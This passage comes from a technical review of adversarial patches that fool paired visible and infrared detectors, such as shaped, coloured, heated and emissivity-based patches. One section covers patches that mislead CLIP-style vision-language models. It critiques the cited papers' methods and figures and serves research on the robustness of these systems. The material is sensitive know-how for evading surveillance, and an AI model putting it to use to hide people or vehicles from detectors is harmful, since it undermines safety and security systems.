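A shape may fool one detector long before it fools the other. To compare candidates, Wei and colleagues measure the progress d of the attack on each detector:

d = (f(clean) − f(patched)) / (f(clean) − t)

Here f is the detector's confidence that a person is present and t is the reporting threshold. Progress is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 when confidence reaches the threshold. The fitness of a shape then depends only on whichever detector it has fooled less:

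J = exp(λ · min(d_vis, d_inf))

In an invented example of one search step, the visible detector has a confidence of 0.90 on clean images, the infrared detector has 0.80, and the threshold for both is 0.50. The search compares an existing shape with a new one.

| | Existing shape | New shape |
|---|---|---|
| Visible confidence | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Infrared confidence | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Visible progress | 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |
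| Infrared progress | 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Sum of progress | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Smaller progress | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| J with λ = 2 | 1.49 | 2.72 |

Adding the two values would favour the existing shape, which has nearly defeated the visible detector but barely affected the infrared one. The fitness J favours the new shape, so the search continues from it. A sum can be even more misleading when one confidence falls far below the threshold. A visible confidence of 0.10 gives a progress of 2.0, so a shape with no effect on the infrared detector would score as highly as one that brought both detectors exactly to the threshold.

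When Wei and colleagues replaced J with the plain sum, the joint success rate against YOLOv3 fell from 73.33 to 50.83 per cent. The sum also reduced AP less than J did in both the visible and the infrared images.

The role of λ is less clear. The attack reportedly improved as λ rose from 1 to 2 and became much weaker at 3. But the published algorithm uses J only to sort shapes and compare them in pairs, and any positive λ produces the same order. Either the full procedure also uses J in some other way, such as to favour fitter shapes as parents, or the difference came from chance.

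### Results against paired detectors

Wei and colleagues attacked pairs of detectors, one for visible images and one for infrared. They counted an attack as successful only when both detectors missed the person, which matches a system that accepts a detection from either camera. They did not test the patch on a fused detector in either version of the paper. A fused detector would have only one confidence score to lower, so there would be no need to balance the patch's effect on two.

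The experiment used 120 image pairs from LLVIP in which the pedestrian was detected with high confidence, with two patches placed on each person. The attack succeeded on 73.33 per cent of pairs against YOLOv3 and 69.17 per cent against Faster R-CNN. Against YOLOv3, AP fell by 99.19 per cent in the visible images but only 74.31 per cent in infrared, so the infrared detector was the main obstacle.

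Plain shapes of the same size, in the same places, did much worse. Circles succeeded on 15 per cent of pairs, while squares, rectangles and triangles ranged from 0 to 5.83 per cent. A white, cool object on the chest is therefore not enough. But the optimised outlines had thousands of attempts on every image pair and the plain shapes had one. A random search with as many attempts would have been a fairer control.

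The longer journal version also searches for the patch's position, changing it together with the shape. This raised success against YOLOv3 to 83.33 per cent, the only result that supports the abstract's claim of "over 80%". Success was exactly 80 per cent against YOLOv7 and between 67.50 and 71.67 per cent against YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, EfficientDet and RetinaNet. The Faster R-CNN figures are identical to those in the conference paper, so the table apparently mixes results with and without the position search.

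Small placement errors made the attack less effective. In digital tests on YOLOv3, moving the patches by three pixels lowered the attack's success rate from 73.33 to 64.17 per cent, and moving them by five pixels lowered it to 55 per cent. Each patch starts as a circle with a radius of 15 pixels, so these shifts are a fifth and a third of that radius.

### Angle and distance

In physical tests, Wei and colleagues filmed a person wearing the aerogel patches for 20 seconds (about 200 frames) in each setting. By default, the person stood indoors, facing the cameras from four metres away.

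| Setting | Joint success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Default | 73.50 |
| Turned 15° | 67.00 |
| Turned 30° | 46.50 |
| Six metres away | 71.00 |
| Sitting | 61.50 |
| Outdoors | 57.00 |

The front-view result is almost the same as the digital one, which is unusual for a physical attack, but two details make it less impressive. With a threshold of 0.7, a frame counted as a success even if a detector's confidence was still 0.69. The 200 frames were also consecutive and showed someone who hardly moved, so they contain far less information than 200 independent images. Two metres of extra distance made little difference, but a 30-degree turn cut the success rate by more than a third.

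The turn changes the outline, which is all the patch has. In the journal version, Wei and colleagues respond with what they call an affine-transformation step. Software locates 33 points on the body, such as the nose and hips, in a frontal image and in an image of the person turned to one side. From the matching points it estimates a matrix H that maps the frontal view to the turned one, ignoring points that fit badly. Applying H to the mask predicts how the patch will look from the side:

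M′ = HM

The search then measures progress for the front, left and right views in both images, and uses the smallest of the six values as the fitness. This is stricter than EOT, whose average can be high even if the shape fails from one view. H is exact only for a flat surface, so it can only approximate a patch on a rounded body.

Wei and colleagues report an average gain of 30 per cent in success rate from this step. The optimised patches also moved from the middle of the body towards its sides. The researchers suggest that a central patch shrinks to a narrow strip when the person turns.

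They ran a similar physical test on a vehicle. The attack's success rate fell from 96.5 per cent at one metre to 83.5 per cent at five metres, and stayed above 80 per cent at angles up to 30 degrees on either side. Five metres is a short distance for a system meant to detect cars on a road.

### Infrared first, colour second

A white patch makes little use of the visible camera's ability to record colour. Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, kept the shared outline but filled it with colour. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, and later papers call the attack TOUAP.

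In the first stage, particle swarm optimisation searches for an eight-cornered polygon that lowers the infrared detector's confidence. Each corner is confined to one of the eight outer squares of a three-by-three grid. The second stage keeps that polygon and lays an 18-by-18 grid of coloured squares over the target. Another particle swarm search adjusts the colours to lower the visible detector's confidence, and only the colours inside the polygon appear on the patch. The physical version is a printed sheet with a cooling layer behind it.

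Splitting the search makes each part easier and removes the need to balance the detectors, but the visible image then has no influence on the shape. Suppose both detectors have a confidence threshold of 0.5. Polygon A lowers the infrared confidence to 0.10, but even its best colours leave the visible confidence at 0.60. Polygon B would lower the infrared confidence to 0.40 and the visible confidence to 0.30. The first stage selects A because its infrared score is lower, and the second stage cannot go back to B, so the attack fails even though B would have succeeded.

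This seems to have cost little in the published tests. Hu and Shi attacked paired YOLOv3 vehicle detectors on LLVIP images and report a joint success rate of 98.17 per cent, compared with 89.73 per cent for the unified patch of Wei and colleagues. (The formula they print for the success rate actually gives the share of failures. This is presumably a slip, since they treat higher values as better.)

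The low query counts suggest that these targets were easy to fool. TOUAP needed 43.38 queries on average, but its swarm has 100 members, and it must test all of them once before it can start improving them. If one query means one patched image submitted to the detectors, the typical attack ended while it was still testing its random starting patches. In a separate test on infrared images alone, the average was 6.08 queries. So many polygons worked that one chosen for infrared alone could usually still succeed in the visible image.

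The polygon's size may explain much of this. If the three-by-three grid spans the target's whole box, as the description implies, the polygon always covers at least the central ninth, and it covers four ninths when each corner is in the middle of its square. Hu and Shi include no test with a random polygon and random colours, so the effect of hiding part of the vehicle is unknown.

In their colour tests, a patch with a single optimised colour still succeeded 90 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate they found for the white patch of Wei and colleagues. The coloured squares raised the success rate by about eight percentage points. TOUAP's joint success rate fell to 50 per cent against DETR, a transformer-based detector.

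Hu and Shi report physical results for each detector separately, but not how often both missed the vehicle at once. The infrared detector missed it at every angle tested, from 30 degrees on one side to 30 on the other. The visible detector always missed it within 15 degrees on either side, but only 50 per cent of the time at one extreme and 81.8 per cent at the other. Its overall miss rate was 87.5 per cent. Since the infrared detector always missed, the joint rate would also be 87.5 per cent, provided both cameras recorded the same moments.

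### A new shape for every image pair

A more basic limitation of both shape attacks is that they optimise a patch for one image pair and then test it on that same pair. A success rate of 73.33 per cent therefore means that the search found an effective shape for each of 88 pedestrians out of 120, but no single shape would necessarily hide that many. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) raises the same objection to two earlier attacks, which it calls "case-by-case", and argues for a universal pattern that works across angles, distances and scenes.

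On a real street, a single shape would have to keep working as the person, the light and the background changed.

The journal version of the unified patch partly answers the objection. Its viewing-angle step makes one shape work from three directions, and the physical tests show that a cut patch can keep working through small movements over 200 frames. But the algorithm still takes only a single image pair as input. The tests on more detectors and on vehicles show that the method works on new targets after a fresh search, not that an existing patch does. Wei and colleagues report no test of a finished shape on another person's images or on a detector that wasn't used in the search.

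A universal shape may be hard to find because an outline has so few adjustable parameters. The multispectral coating used one design for a whole dataset, but that design had separate visible and infrared patterns and was made with full access to the detector's gradients.

### A fractal patch for vision-language models

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) again uses a shared outline, this time to attack vision-language models, which relate images to text. Its attack, CFGPatch (curved-edge fractal geometric adversarial patch), starts with a triangle that contains smaller triangles at three levels, then replaces the straight edges with adjustable Bézier curves. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), which attacks only infrared models, also builds its patch from curved edges.

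CFGPatch uses this outline in both images and fills it with a twisted spiral texture, in colour for the visible image and in grey for the infrared one, with separate settings for each. Particle swarm optimisation adjusts the outline and both textures for each image pair, so the objection about single pairs applies here too.

The main targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that can classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each possible class. Chen and colleagues also used a paired system, with the original model for visible images and an adapted copy for infrared ones. They counted only image pairs that both models had classified correctly before the attack, and an attack succeeded only if both then chose a wrong class.

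The search minimises a joint loss:

loss = max(ℓ_vis, ℓ_inf) + 0.55 · min(ℓ_vis, ℓ_inf) + λ · |r_vis − r_inf|

Each ℓ falls as a wrong class overtakes the correct one, and r is the wrong class's lead. The first term puts most weight on the model that is harder to fool, as Wei and colleagues' fitness function does. The second still gives some weight to progress on the easier model, and the third penalises an uneven attack.

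The table gives joint success rates in per cent. "Random search" uses the same kind of patch without the swarm.

| Patch | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified patch | 14.10 | 17.72 | 8.06 | 12.81 |
| TOUAP | 25.64 | 36.10 | 25.27 | 27.09 |
| CFGPatch, random search | 54.49 | 65.19 | 59.14 | 64.53 |
| CFGPatch | 67.82 | 77.22 | 68.28 | 73.89 |

Random search achieved 80 to 87 per cent of CFGPatch's success rate, so most of CFGPatch's lead over the older attacks comes from the kind of patch rather than the swarm search. Removing the spiral texture lowered the success rate by 10 to 22 points, and straightening the edges lowered it by 6 to 17. Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the image each patch covered, so some of the lead could come from patch size.

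Chen and colleagues then gave the same patched images to models that write captions or answer questions, without optimising the patches further. GPT-5 judged the results. Caption scores fell by 8 to 15 points on visible images and 13 to 20 on infrared ones. The researchers describe this as transfer between tasks, but the captioning models use the same types of image encoder as two of the attacked classifiers, so the patch may simply disturb a component that both tasks share.

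Chen and colleagues used an image-translation method to generate infrared versions of 300 ordinary photographs, without using a thermal camera in the experiment. The two textures are also independent, so the search does not ensure that a real surface could produce both.

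## Giving one surface a pattern in both images, from sun-heated colour to emissivity, 2025 to 2026

Shape attacks do not need to link a patch's colours to its infrared brightness, and CFGPatch does not account for this link. Since 2025, other researchers have included a physical link between the visible and infrared images in the optimisation. One team used sunlight, which heats dark colours more than pale ones. Another made the pattern from materials with different emissivities.

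### Colours that warm unevenly

In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) printed colour gradients on foam boards and photographed them with visible and infrared cameras at the same time. The colours appeared as different grey levels in infrared because they had absorbed different amounts of sunlight. Black absorbed more than white, and green more than red. The earlier estimate that a print has only about 5 per cent of its wearer's infrared contrast assumed that all the inks were at one temperature, but sunlight heats them to different temperatures.

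Long and colleagues describe the effect with an equilibrium formula:

T = (αG / (εσ) + T_amb⁴)^(1/4)

T is the temperature of the surface, α the fraction of sunlight it absorbs, G the strength of the sunlight in watts per square metre, and T_amb the temperature of the surroundings. The formula holds because the surface absorbs αG and warms until it loses the same amount by radiation, which happens when εσ(T⁴ − T_amb⁴) = αG.

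The paper gives absorptivities of about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white but no resulting temperatures. The following illustrative calculation, which is not from the paper, assumes strong sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, an emissivity of 0.9 and air at 300 K (27 °C).

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed sunlight, αG (W/m²) | 720 | 160 |
| αG / (εσ), in billions of K⁴ | 14.1 | 3.1 |
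| The same plus T_amb⁴ (8.1) | 22.2 | 11.2 |
| Temperature | 386 K (113 °C) | 326 K (52 °C) |

A real printed board would stay below 113 °C because moving air carries heat away, a process called convection that the formula leaves out. Convection cools the hotter colour more. If it removes 10 watts per square metre for each degree above air temperature, roughly as in a light breeze, black settles at about 343 K and white at about 310 K. The gap shrinks from 60 degrees to 33, which is still over three times the difference between the person and the wall in the earlier example. Strong sun therefore gives an attacker plenty of infrared contrast.

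Without sunlight, G is zero and the first term disappears. Both colours are then at air temperature, and the pattern is gone.

### Predicting the grey level of a colour

The optimisation itself doesn't use this formula. Long and colleagues instead trained an RGB-to-infrared adapter on their photographs of the boards, in which each coloured pixel has a matching infrared grey level. The adapter is a three-layer perceptron, a small and simple neural network. It takes the red, green and blue values of one pixel and outputs one grey level. Training minimises the mean squared error:

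L_mse = (1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a colour, f(xᵢ) is the predicted grey level, yᵢ is the photographed grey level and N is the number of pixels. If the adapter predicts 150 and 90 for two pixels whose photographed levels are 140 and 95, the error is (100 + 25) / 2 = 62.5.

In the patch equation, the adapter F computes the infrared content from the visible content, so X′_inf = F(X′_vis). Because gradients can pass through F, the optimiser can calculate how a small change in a printed colour would affect the confidence of both the visible and infrared detectors, and adjust the colour accordingly. F turns three colour values into one grey level, so many colours share almost the same level. The optimiser can therefore often change a colour to suit the visible detector while barely altering the infrared image.

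The adapter gives each colour one fixed grey level, but a real board's infrared appearance depends on the strength of the sun, the wind and how long the board has been outside. The adapter also handles every pixel separately, so it ignores heat spreading between colours. Long and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched infrared photographs of finished patches, but they support this with example images and give no error figure.

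### Training one patch for many vehicles

Unlike the outlines of Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), CDUPatch is a universal patch. Its training minimises

L_adv = γ · L_tv + δ · L_ap

L_ap is the average confidence of the boxes around patched vehicles, and L_tv is a smoothness penalty. The weights γ and δ are 2.5 and 1. During training, EOT varies the patch's rotation, size, brightness and blur.

Most vehicles in aerial datasets appear at similar sizes, because drones took the pictures from similar heights, so a patch trained on them may fail at other distances. To vary the sizes, Long and colleagues used *multi-scale clipping*, which takes crops of different sizes around vehicles in high-resolution images, so a car fills a large part of one training image and a small part of another. They also collected MSDrone, a dataset of over 2,000 visible-infrared image pairs taken at varying distances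 and angles, and trained the patch on it together with the enlarged DroneVehicle set.

In digital tests on DroneVehicle, with the patch covering at most 30 per cent of each vehicle, CDUPatch's attack success rate ranged from 57.5 per cent on YOLOv8 to 70.4 per cent on YOLOv3. A random patch reached 2.4 to 11.2 per cent, and the unified patch of Wei and colleagues 33.7 to 46.9 per cent. CDUPatch also came first on the other three datasets, although the shape attacks it beat normally run a new search for each image pair. When patches made for one detector were tested on another, the success rate fell to between 45.2 and 57.4 per cent. Later papers disagree about how strong CDUPatch is.

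They measured the contributions of the adapter and the extra data on MSDrone. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version | YOLOv5, visible | YOLOv5, infrared | YOLOv8, visible | YOLOv8, infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adapter | 41.3 | 20.7 | 38.5 | 23.3 |
| Without clipping and MSDrone | 55.9 | 59.8 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Full CDUPatch | 69.2 | 73.8 | 63.0 | 67.4 |

The adapter more than triples infrared success on YOLOv5, but it also raises visible success by 28 points, which is odd. The adapter does not change what the visible camera records, and having to fool a second detector should, if anything, slightly weaken the visible attack. The version without the adapter may have been trained differently in other ways, in which case the adapter contributes less than the table implies.

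The success rates in the main comparison are averages of the two detectors' separate rates, not the share of vehicles that both detectors miss. For YOLOv5 on MSDrone, the published 71.5 per cent is exactly the average of 69.2 and 73.8, and the 65.2 per cent for YOLOv8 is also an average. If the two detectors failed independently, both would miss about 51 per cent of vehicles in the YOLOv5 test, but the true joint rate could lie anywhere between 43 and 69 per cent.

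When Long and colleagues raised YOLOv5's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the attack's success rate rose from 64.0 to 75.6 per cent. A higher threshold makes the attacker's task easier, because the detector discards more of its own boxes, so the result at 0.3 is more impressive. Long and colleagues instead present the rise as a sign of strength under stricter conditions.

### Boards on car roofs

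For the physical tests, the team put printed boards 1.2 metres square on car roofs and filmed them from drones. The patch worked from all sides and at distances from about 10 to 90 or 100 metres, but stopped working once the vehicle's heading turned more than 50 or 60 degrees relative to the camera. The researchers judged a patch effective within these ranges, but the ranges don't measure how often it failed there.

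A comparison with plain boards is more informative, because it separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of a roof. In the visible image, single-colour boards succeeded 2.9 to 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for the optimised patch. In infrared, the boards succeeded 4.6 to 10.9 per cent of the time and the patch 75.6 per cent. In earlier studies, blank boards and random grids accounted for much of an attack's effect. Here, covering about 30 per cent of the vehicle did very little, so the pattern must account for nearly all of the patch's effect.

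### After sunset

Long and colleagues argue that solar radiation is always present, in cloudy as well as sunny weather, so the infrared texture is consistently observable. This is partly right during the day. If thick cloud cuts sunlight to 100 watts per square metre, the formula, with the same allowance for convection, still gives a temperature for black that is 4 to 5 degrees higher than for white. A good thermal camera can easily record that difference, but it is about a seventh of the contrast in strong sun, and the adapter predicts the same grey levels in both cases.

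The claim fails at night because the temperature pattern disappears. The inks may differ slightly in emissivity, but the board would look almost plain in infrared. The best available guide to its remaining effect is probably the single-colour boards, which had an infrared success rate of 11 per cent or less. Failure at night is important because operators add infrared cameras largely for use in the dark. The team varied size, distance, viewing angle and heading in its physical tests, but not the time of day.

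The digital tests do not reveal the problem because the adapter gives a colour the same infrared grey level at any hour, even though LLVIP consists mostly of very dark street scenes and DroneVehicle includes night flights. CDUPatch's success rates of 63.0 to 73.2 per cent on LLVIP were therefore measured largely on night scenes, using a pattern that only daylight could produce.

### Heaters and insulation

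*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from the same lead researcher, describes a black T-shirt that uses powered heaters instead of the sun. Its printed pattern is hidden under a heat-sensitive dye that turns transparent at about 30 °C. When flexible heaters under the fabric warm the dye, the coloured pattern appears in the visible image and the heaters' outline appears in the infrared image.

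The optimisation first searches for a polygon that fools the infrared detector, then for colours that fool the visible one, much as TOUAP does. But it carries several good polygons into the second stage, which reduces the risk of settling on a shape that no colours work with. In digital tests, the attack succeeded 80.2 to 88.6 per cent of the time in infrared on LLVIP, and 38.4 to 54.4 per cent of the time in visible light on INRIA, a dataset of photographs of people. Because those rates come from different images, they don't show how often the attack fools both detectors at once. For the finished shirt, Long and colleagues report success above 80 per cent in real surveillance settings and a switching time of under 50 seconds. On a day warmer than 30 °C, the dye would presumably clear without the heaters, and a heater at 30 °C would hardly stand out against the shirt.

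MoXAttack (Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the target's own heat. According to *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), MoXAttack varies the placement and thickness of insulating material to change how warm the surface appears, and optimises the surface's visible texture at the same time. Varying the thickness gives more infrared grey levels than the on-or-off insulation of the earlier infrared clothing. The pattern doesn't need sun, but the target must be warmer or colder than its surroundings. Huang and colleagues left MoXAttack out of their experiments because they considered its published description too incomplete to reproduce the method.

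Another option is to put the visible and thermal patterns on separate areas of the clothing, so that no part has to carry a pattern for both cameras. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* does this, optimising the two patterns together on a three-dimensional model of the clothing.

### A pattern made of materials

Huang and colleagues object to every design that creates its infrared pattern through temperature. Light, wind, weather and the state of the target all affect temperature, so the pattern changes with them. Emissivity belongs to the material and hardly changes over the range from −20 to 50 °C. MEC-Patch, whose name stands for material emissivity control, therefore builds its pattern from pieces with different emissivities and assumes that they all share one temperature. It calculates the infrared grey level as

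I = M(ε · σT⁴)

where M converts radiation into the camera's grey scale. If the temperature rises, T⁴ multiplies every piece's radiation by the same factor. From −20 to 50 °C that factor is about 2.7, but under this formula a piece with an emissivity of 0.90 always emits six times as much as one with 0.15.

Their paper also criticises existing methods, including MAP, for overlooking emissivity. That is unfair to MAP, which used the emissivities of metals and sandpaper to produce its infrared grey levels. The later multispectral coating did the same with transparent films. The paper's real advance is a search over a large library in which every material has both a colour and an emissivity.

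The library holds 26 materials, including aluminium foil, with an emissivity of 0.04, and rubber, with 0.90. Some materials come in several colours with little or no change in emissivity. Thinly anodised aluminium can be natural, red, green or gold, always with an emissivity of 0.25, and ceramics come in seven colours at around 0.85. A patch could therefore have a coloured pattern in the visible image and a quite different pattern in the infrared image.

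Dark colours are harder to combine with low emissivity than the paper suggests. The library contains no material matching the paper's main example, aluminium with a dark coating and an emissivity of about 0.15. The entry with an emissivity of 0.15 is light-grey stainless steel. The two black versions of anodised aluminium have emissivities of 0.55 and 0.82, because the thicker coating that darkens them also raises their emissivity.

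### Searching over discrete choices

MEC-Patch describes each candidate with three sets of numbers, which the paper calls genes. The first gives the patch's centre relative to the vehicle's box, so the position scales with the vehicle. The second gives two lengths, a and b, that determine the outline:

r(θ) = √((a cos θ)² + (b sin θ)²)

Here r is the distance from the centre to the edge in direction θ. Equal lengths give a circle and unequal ones an oval. (The paper calls it an ellipse, but the equation for an ellipse is different, and a very elongated version of this curve narrows at the waist.)

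The third set assigns a material to every cell of a "dartboard" divided into rings and sectors. With three rings and eight sectors, for example, 26 materials could fill the 24 cells in about 10³⁴ ways. Because these choices are discrete, Huang and colleagues used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several competing goals.

NSGA-II scores each candidate on attack strength, colour difference from the background, and area, without adding the scores together. Suppose candidate A leaves the detector with a confidence of 0.30, has a colour difference of 40 and covers 28 per cent of the vehicle, while candidate B has 0.35, 45 and 30 per cent. A is better on all three counts, so B ranks lower. Candidate C, with 0.50, 15 and 12 per cent, attacks less well than A but is smaller and less conspicuous, so neither outranks the other and both can survive. The algorithm then combines and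 mutates good candidates, favouring those unlike their neighbours to keep the population varied. The researchers ran it with 60 candidates for 80 generations.

However, they make the final selection by lowest attack loss alone. Colour difference and area influence only the search, so the selected candidate probably tends towards the maximum permitted size, 30 per cent of the vehicle's box. The attack score is a weighted sum over the visible and infrared images, so it has the same weakness as the plain sum that Wei and colleagues tested.

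A patch could also do well on average by succeeding in easy scenes and failing in hard ones. To prevent this, the researchers keep a pool of scenes, such as sunny, snowy and night-time ones, and draw five for each generation. Scenes in which the detector remains confident become more likely to be drawn:

new weight = 0.9 × old weight + 0.1 × exp(c) / (sum of exp(c) over all scenes)

Here c is the detector's average remaining confidence in the scene. With two scenes, equal starting weights of 0.5, and remaining confidences of 0.8 and 0.3, the new weights are 0.512 and 0.488. These small changes accumulate over generations, whereas EOT gives each random condition a fixed probability. Huang and colleagues report that resampling with these weights slowed progress at first but eventually raised success by about 15 percentage points over uniform sampling.

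### What the digital tests found

The table gives the success rates on DroneVehicle that appear in the MEC-Patch paper, in per cent.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 11.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| CDUPatch | 70.4 | 66.7 | 57.5 | – | 63.2 |
| MEC-Patch | 72.5 | 77.7 | 81.7 | 73.7 | 64.1 |

MEC-Patch's lead over CDUPatch ranges from under one point on Faster R-CNN to 24 points on YOLOv8. But the CDUPatch figures are identical to those in its own paper, so Huang and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the attack on their own detectors. The two papers also define success differently. Long and colleagues count the drop in the number of detected objects, while Huang and colleagues also count vehicles that the detector misclassifies.

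It's also unclear whether MEC-Patch counts an attack as a success only when both the visible and infrared detectors fail. An ablation with YOLOv5 reports success rates of 64.2 per cent in the visible image and 76.8 per cent in infrared. The main table's figure for DroneVehicle, 77.7 per cent, is higher than both, but a joint rate on the same images could not exceed 64.2 per cent. Either the ablation used different images, or a success in the main table doesn't mean that both detectors failed.

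Patches succeeded 36.3 to 62.7 per cent of the time on detectors other than the one used in the search. Success was lowest on YOLOv11, at no more than 40.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute the transfer to their physical model of emissivity, which does not depend on any particular network, but a comparison with CDUPatch shows no visible advantage from it. Across the four detectors that both papers tested, MEC-Patch averages 74.0 per cent on the detector it was optimised for and 57.6 per cent on the others, while CDUPatch averages 64.5 and 50.5 per cent. Both therefore keep about 78 per cent of their original success.

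In simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, MEC-Patch succeeded 53.5 to 59.0 per cent of the time, depending on the detector. The unified patch of Wei and colleagues succeeded 15.2 to 21.4 per cent of the time, and a random patch at most 1.4 per cent. Each figure averages over all the scenes, so the small spread across detectors doesn't show that performance is stable from scene to scene. The comparison also leaves out CDUPatch, which is a serious gap because the argument for emissivity is that sun-heated patterns fail when conditions change, and this experiment could have tested that.

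Fitting infrared grey levels without the material model cut infrared success on YOLOv5 from 76.8 to 17.4 per cent, and visible success from 64.2 to 36.3. Results on YOLOv11 were similar. The test images come from a renderer that applies the same material model, so a patch optimised under different rules was bound to do worse. This makes the drop weak evidence that the physical model is essential, though Huang and colleagues treat it as proof. Removing the position search lowered success about as much, to 18.5 per cent in infrared and 32.4 in the visible image. Using a fixed rectangular shape lowered it less, to 42.1 and 45.8 per cent.

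### Reflected radiation and the missing contrast

The formula behind MEC-Patch counts only the radiation that a surface emits. With reflected radiation included, a thermal camera receives

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴

where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings. The table applies this to two pieces of a patch at 300 K. The values are in watts per square metre. This is a separate check that Huang and colleagues don't make, and it treats the surroundings as a black body at one temperature.

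| Radiation counted | ε = 0.90 | ε = 0.15 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission only | 413 | 69 | 6.0 |
| With surroundings at 260 K | 439 | 289 | 1.5 |
| With surroundings at 300 K | 459 | 459 | 1.0 |
| With surroundings at 320 K | 473 | 574 | 0.8 |

When the surroundings are 40 degrees colder than the patch, the ratio falls from 6 to about 1.5. The pattern vanishes when the temperatures are equal and reverses when the surroundings are warmer, making the low-emissivity pieces brighter. Because the contrast depends on this temperature difference, the weather still affects a patch that uses emissivity.

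Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that a full account would include radiation from the environment and the sun, but argue that a vehicle on the road is typically warmer than its surroundings, so its own emission dominates and the relative contrast remains. They are right that the order of the grey levels is preserved, because pieces with higher emissivity look brighter as long as the patch is warmer than its surroundings. But they overestimate how much of the radiation is emitted rather than reflected. In the 260 K example, the piece with an emissivity of 0.15 emits 69 watts per square metre and reflects 220. Its emission would exceed its reflection only if the surroundings were below about 195 K (−79 °C).

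A patch on a car roof mostly reflects the sky, which is very cold in thermal infrared when clear, so its pattern might keep good contrast when seen from a drone on a clear night. Under low cloud, under trees or in a car park, the surroundings are closer to the roof's temperature, and much of the pattern would fade.

Sunlight causes a different difficulty, because pieces with different colours and emissivities don't stay at the same temperature. By the equilibrium formula in *CDUPatch*, a surface warms until its emission εσT⁴ equals αG + εσT_amb⁴. Adding the reflected part, (1 − ε)σT_amb⁴, gives a total of αG + σT_amb⁴, which doesn't depend on emissivity. A low-emissivity piece gets hotter until it sends out as much radiation as its neighbours, apart from any difference in the sunlight they absorb. Real pieces also lose heat to the air and the car's body, which keeps their temperatures closer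 together and preserves some of the emissivity contrast. A renderer that gives all the pieces one temperature leaves out this partial cancellation.

All the evidence for MEC-Patch comes from rendered patches. The infrared renderer calculates brightness from emission alone, so its images preserve the sixfold contrast in snow, desert and city scenes. The multi-scene test therefore shows that the optimised arrangement fools the detectors if real materials keep that contrast, but not whether they would.

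*AdvDyn*, an infrared-only attack, uses a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes by 0.32 when a voltage is applied. Thermal images showed a difference of only 2 to 3 °C between the panel's low- and high-emissivity areas. If the emissivity fell from 0.90 to 0.58 at 300 K, for example, the formula with emission alone would predict an apparent difference of about 31 °C. With reflection included, it would predict a difference of 2 to 3 °C for a surface 6 to 9 °C warmer than its surroundings.

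Even this faint pattern affected the detector. In open country, a version of the panel's pattern optimised for that setting succeeded 82.35 per cent of the time, compared with 68.63 per cent for one optimised for cities. In a city, the open-country pattern succeeded 41.67 per cent of the time and the city pattern 56.25 per cent. Results for a fixed version made of foil and tape also varied with the setting: its general-purpose pattern succeeded 94.45 per cent of the time indoors and 52.78 per cent in a city. Emissivity patterns can work on real infrared cameras, but a pattern that suits one background can do much worse against another.

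## Black-box patches against segmentation, crowd counting and image fusion, 2026

Most two-camera attacks try to make a detector miss an object. Li and colleagues instead used AP-PCO, a black-box search, to attack dense prediction networks. AP-PCO outperformed the adapted PAP and APAM patches on a crowd counter.

### An output at every pixel

An attacker can target the confidence score of each box a detector outputs, but a dense prediction network has no boxes to suppress. A circular patch with a radius of 40 pixels covers about 5,000 pixels, or 1.6 per cent of a 640-by-480 image. If a segmentation network mislabelled only those pixels, the rest of its output would stay the same. To do serious damage, the patch has to change the output in places it doesn't cover.

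A patch can change the output at pixels it doesn't cover because the output at each pixel also depends on the surrounding input. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values, so the area that influences a pixel grows with each layer. Many networks also calculate weights from the whole image and apply them everywhere, so a local disturbance can spread much further.

The three tasks differ in how much of the output a patch must corrupt. A crowd counter sums its density map, so a false blob worth 30 people adds 30 to the total even if the rest of the map is correct. Segmentation scores usually drop sharply only if the network mislabels large areas. Image fusion is probably the hardest to disrupt, because a fusion network computes each output pixel mostly from the same location in the two inputs. The patch may reappear in the fused image without affecting the rest of it.

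### A patch in 33 numbers

AP-PCO uses a circular patch at the same position in both images. Three numbers give its centre (x, y) and radius r, and the centre must stay at least r pixels from the image's edges. The other parameters are a short list of RGB colours. These fill the circle's pixels in rotation, so if the list is red, green and blue, the first pixel is red, the second green, the third blue and the fourth red again.

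A patch with ten colours needs 33 numbers, while choosing every pixel's colour separately would take about 15,000 for a patch with a radius of 40 pixels. Using so few numbers makes a search without gradients practical but rules out most patterns. The attacker can choose which colours alternate but cannot draw a shape with them. The infrared patch uses the same colours, converted to grey and reduced in intensity.

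AP-PCO doesn't use gradients, which would be awkward here. The circle includes or excludes whole pixels, so a tiny shift of its centre has no effect until a pixel crosses the edge, and then the image changes abruptly. Segmentation scores also jump, because each pixel gets one label or another.

To explain why they optimise position and colour together, Li and colleagues approximate the patch's effect on the attack score J as

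ΔJ ≈ Σ (∂J/∂X) · δX

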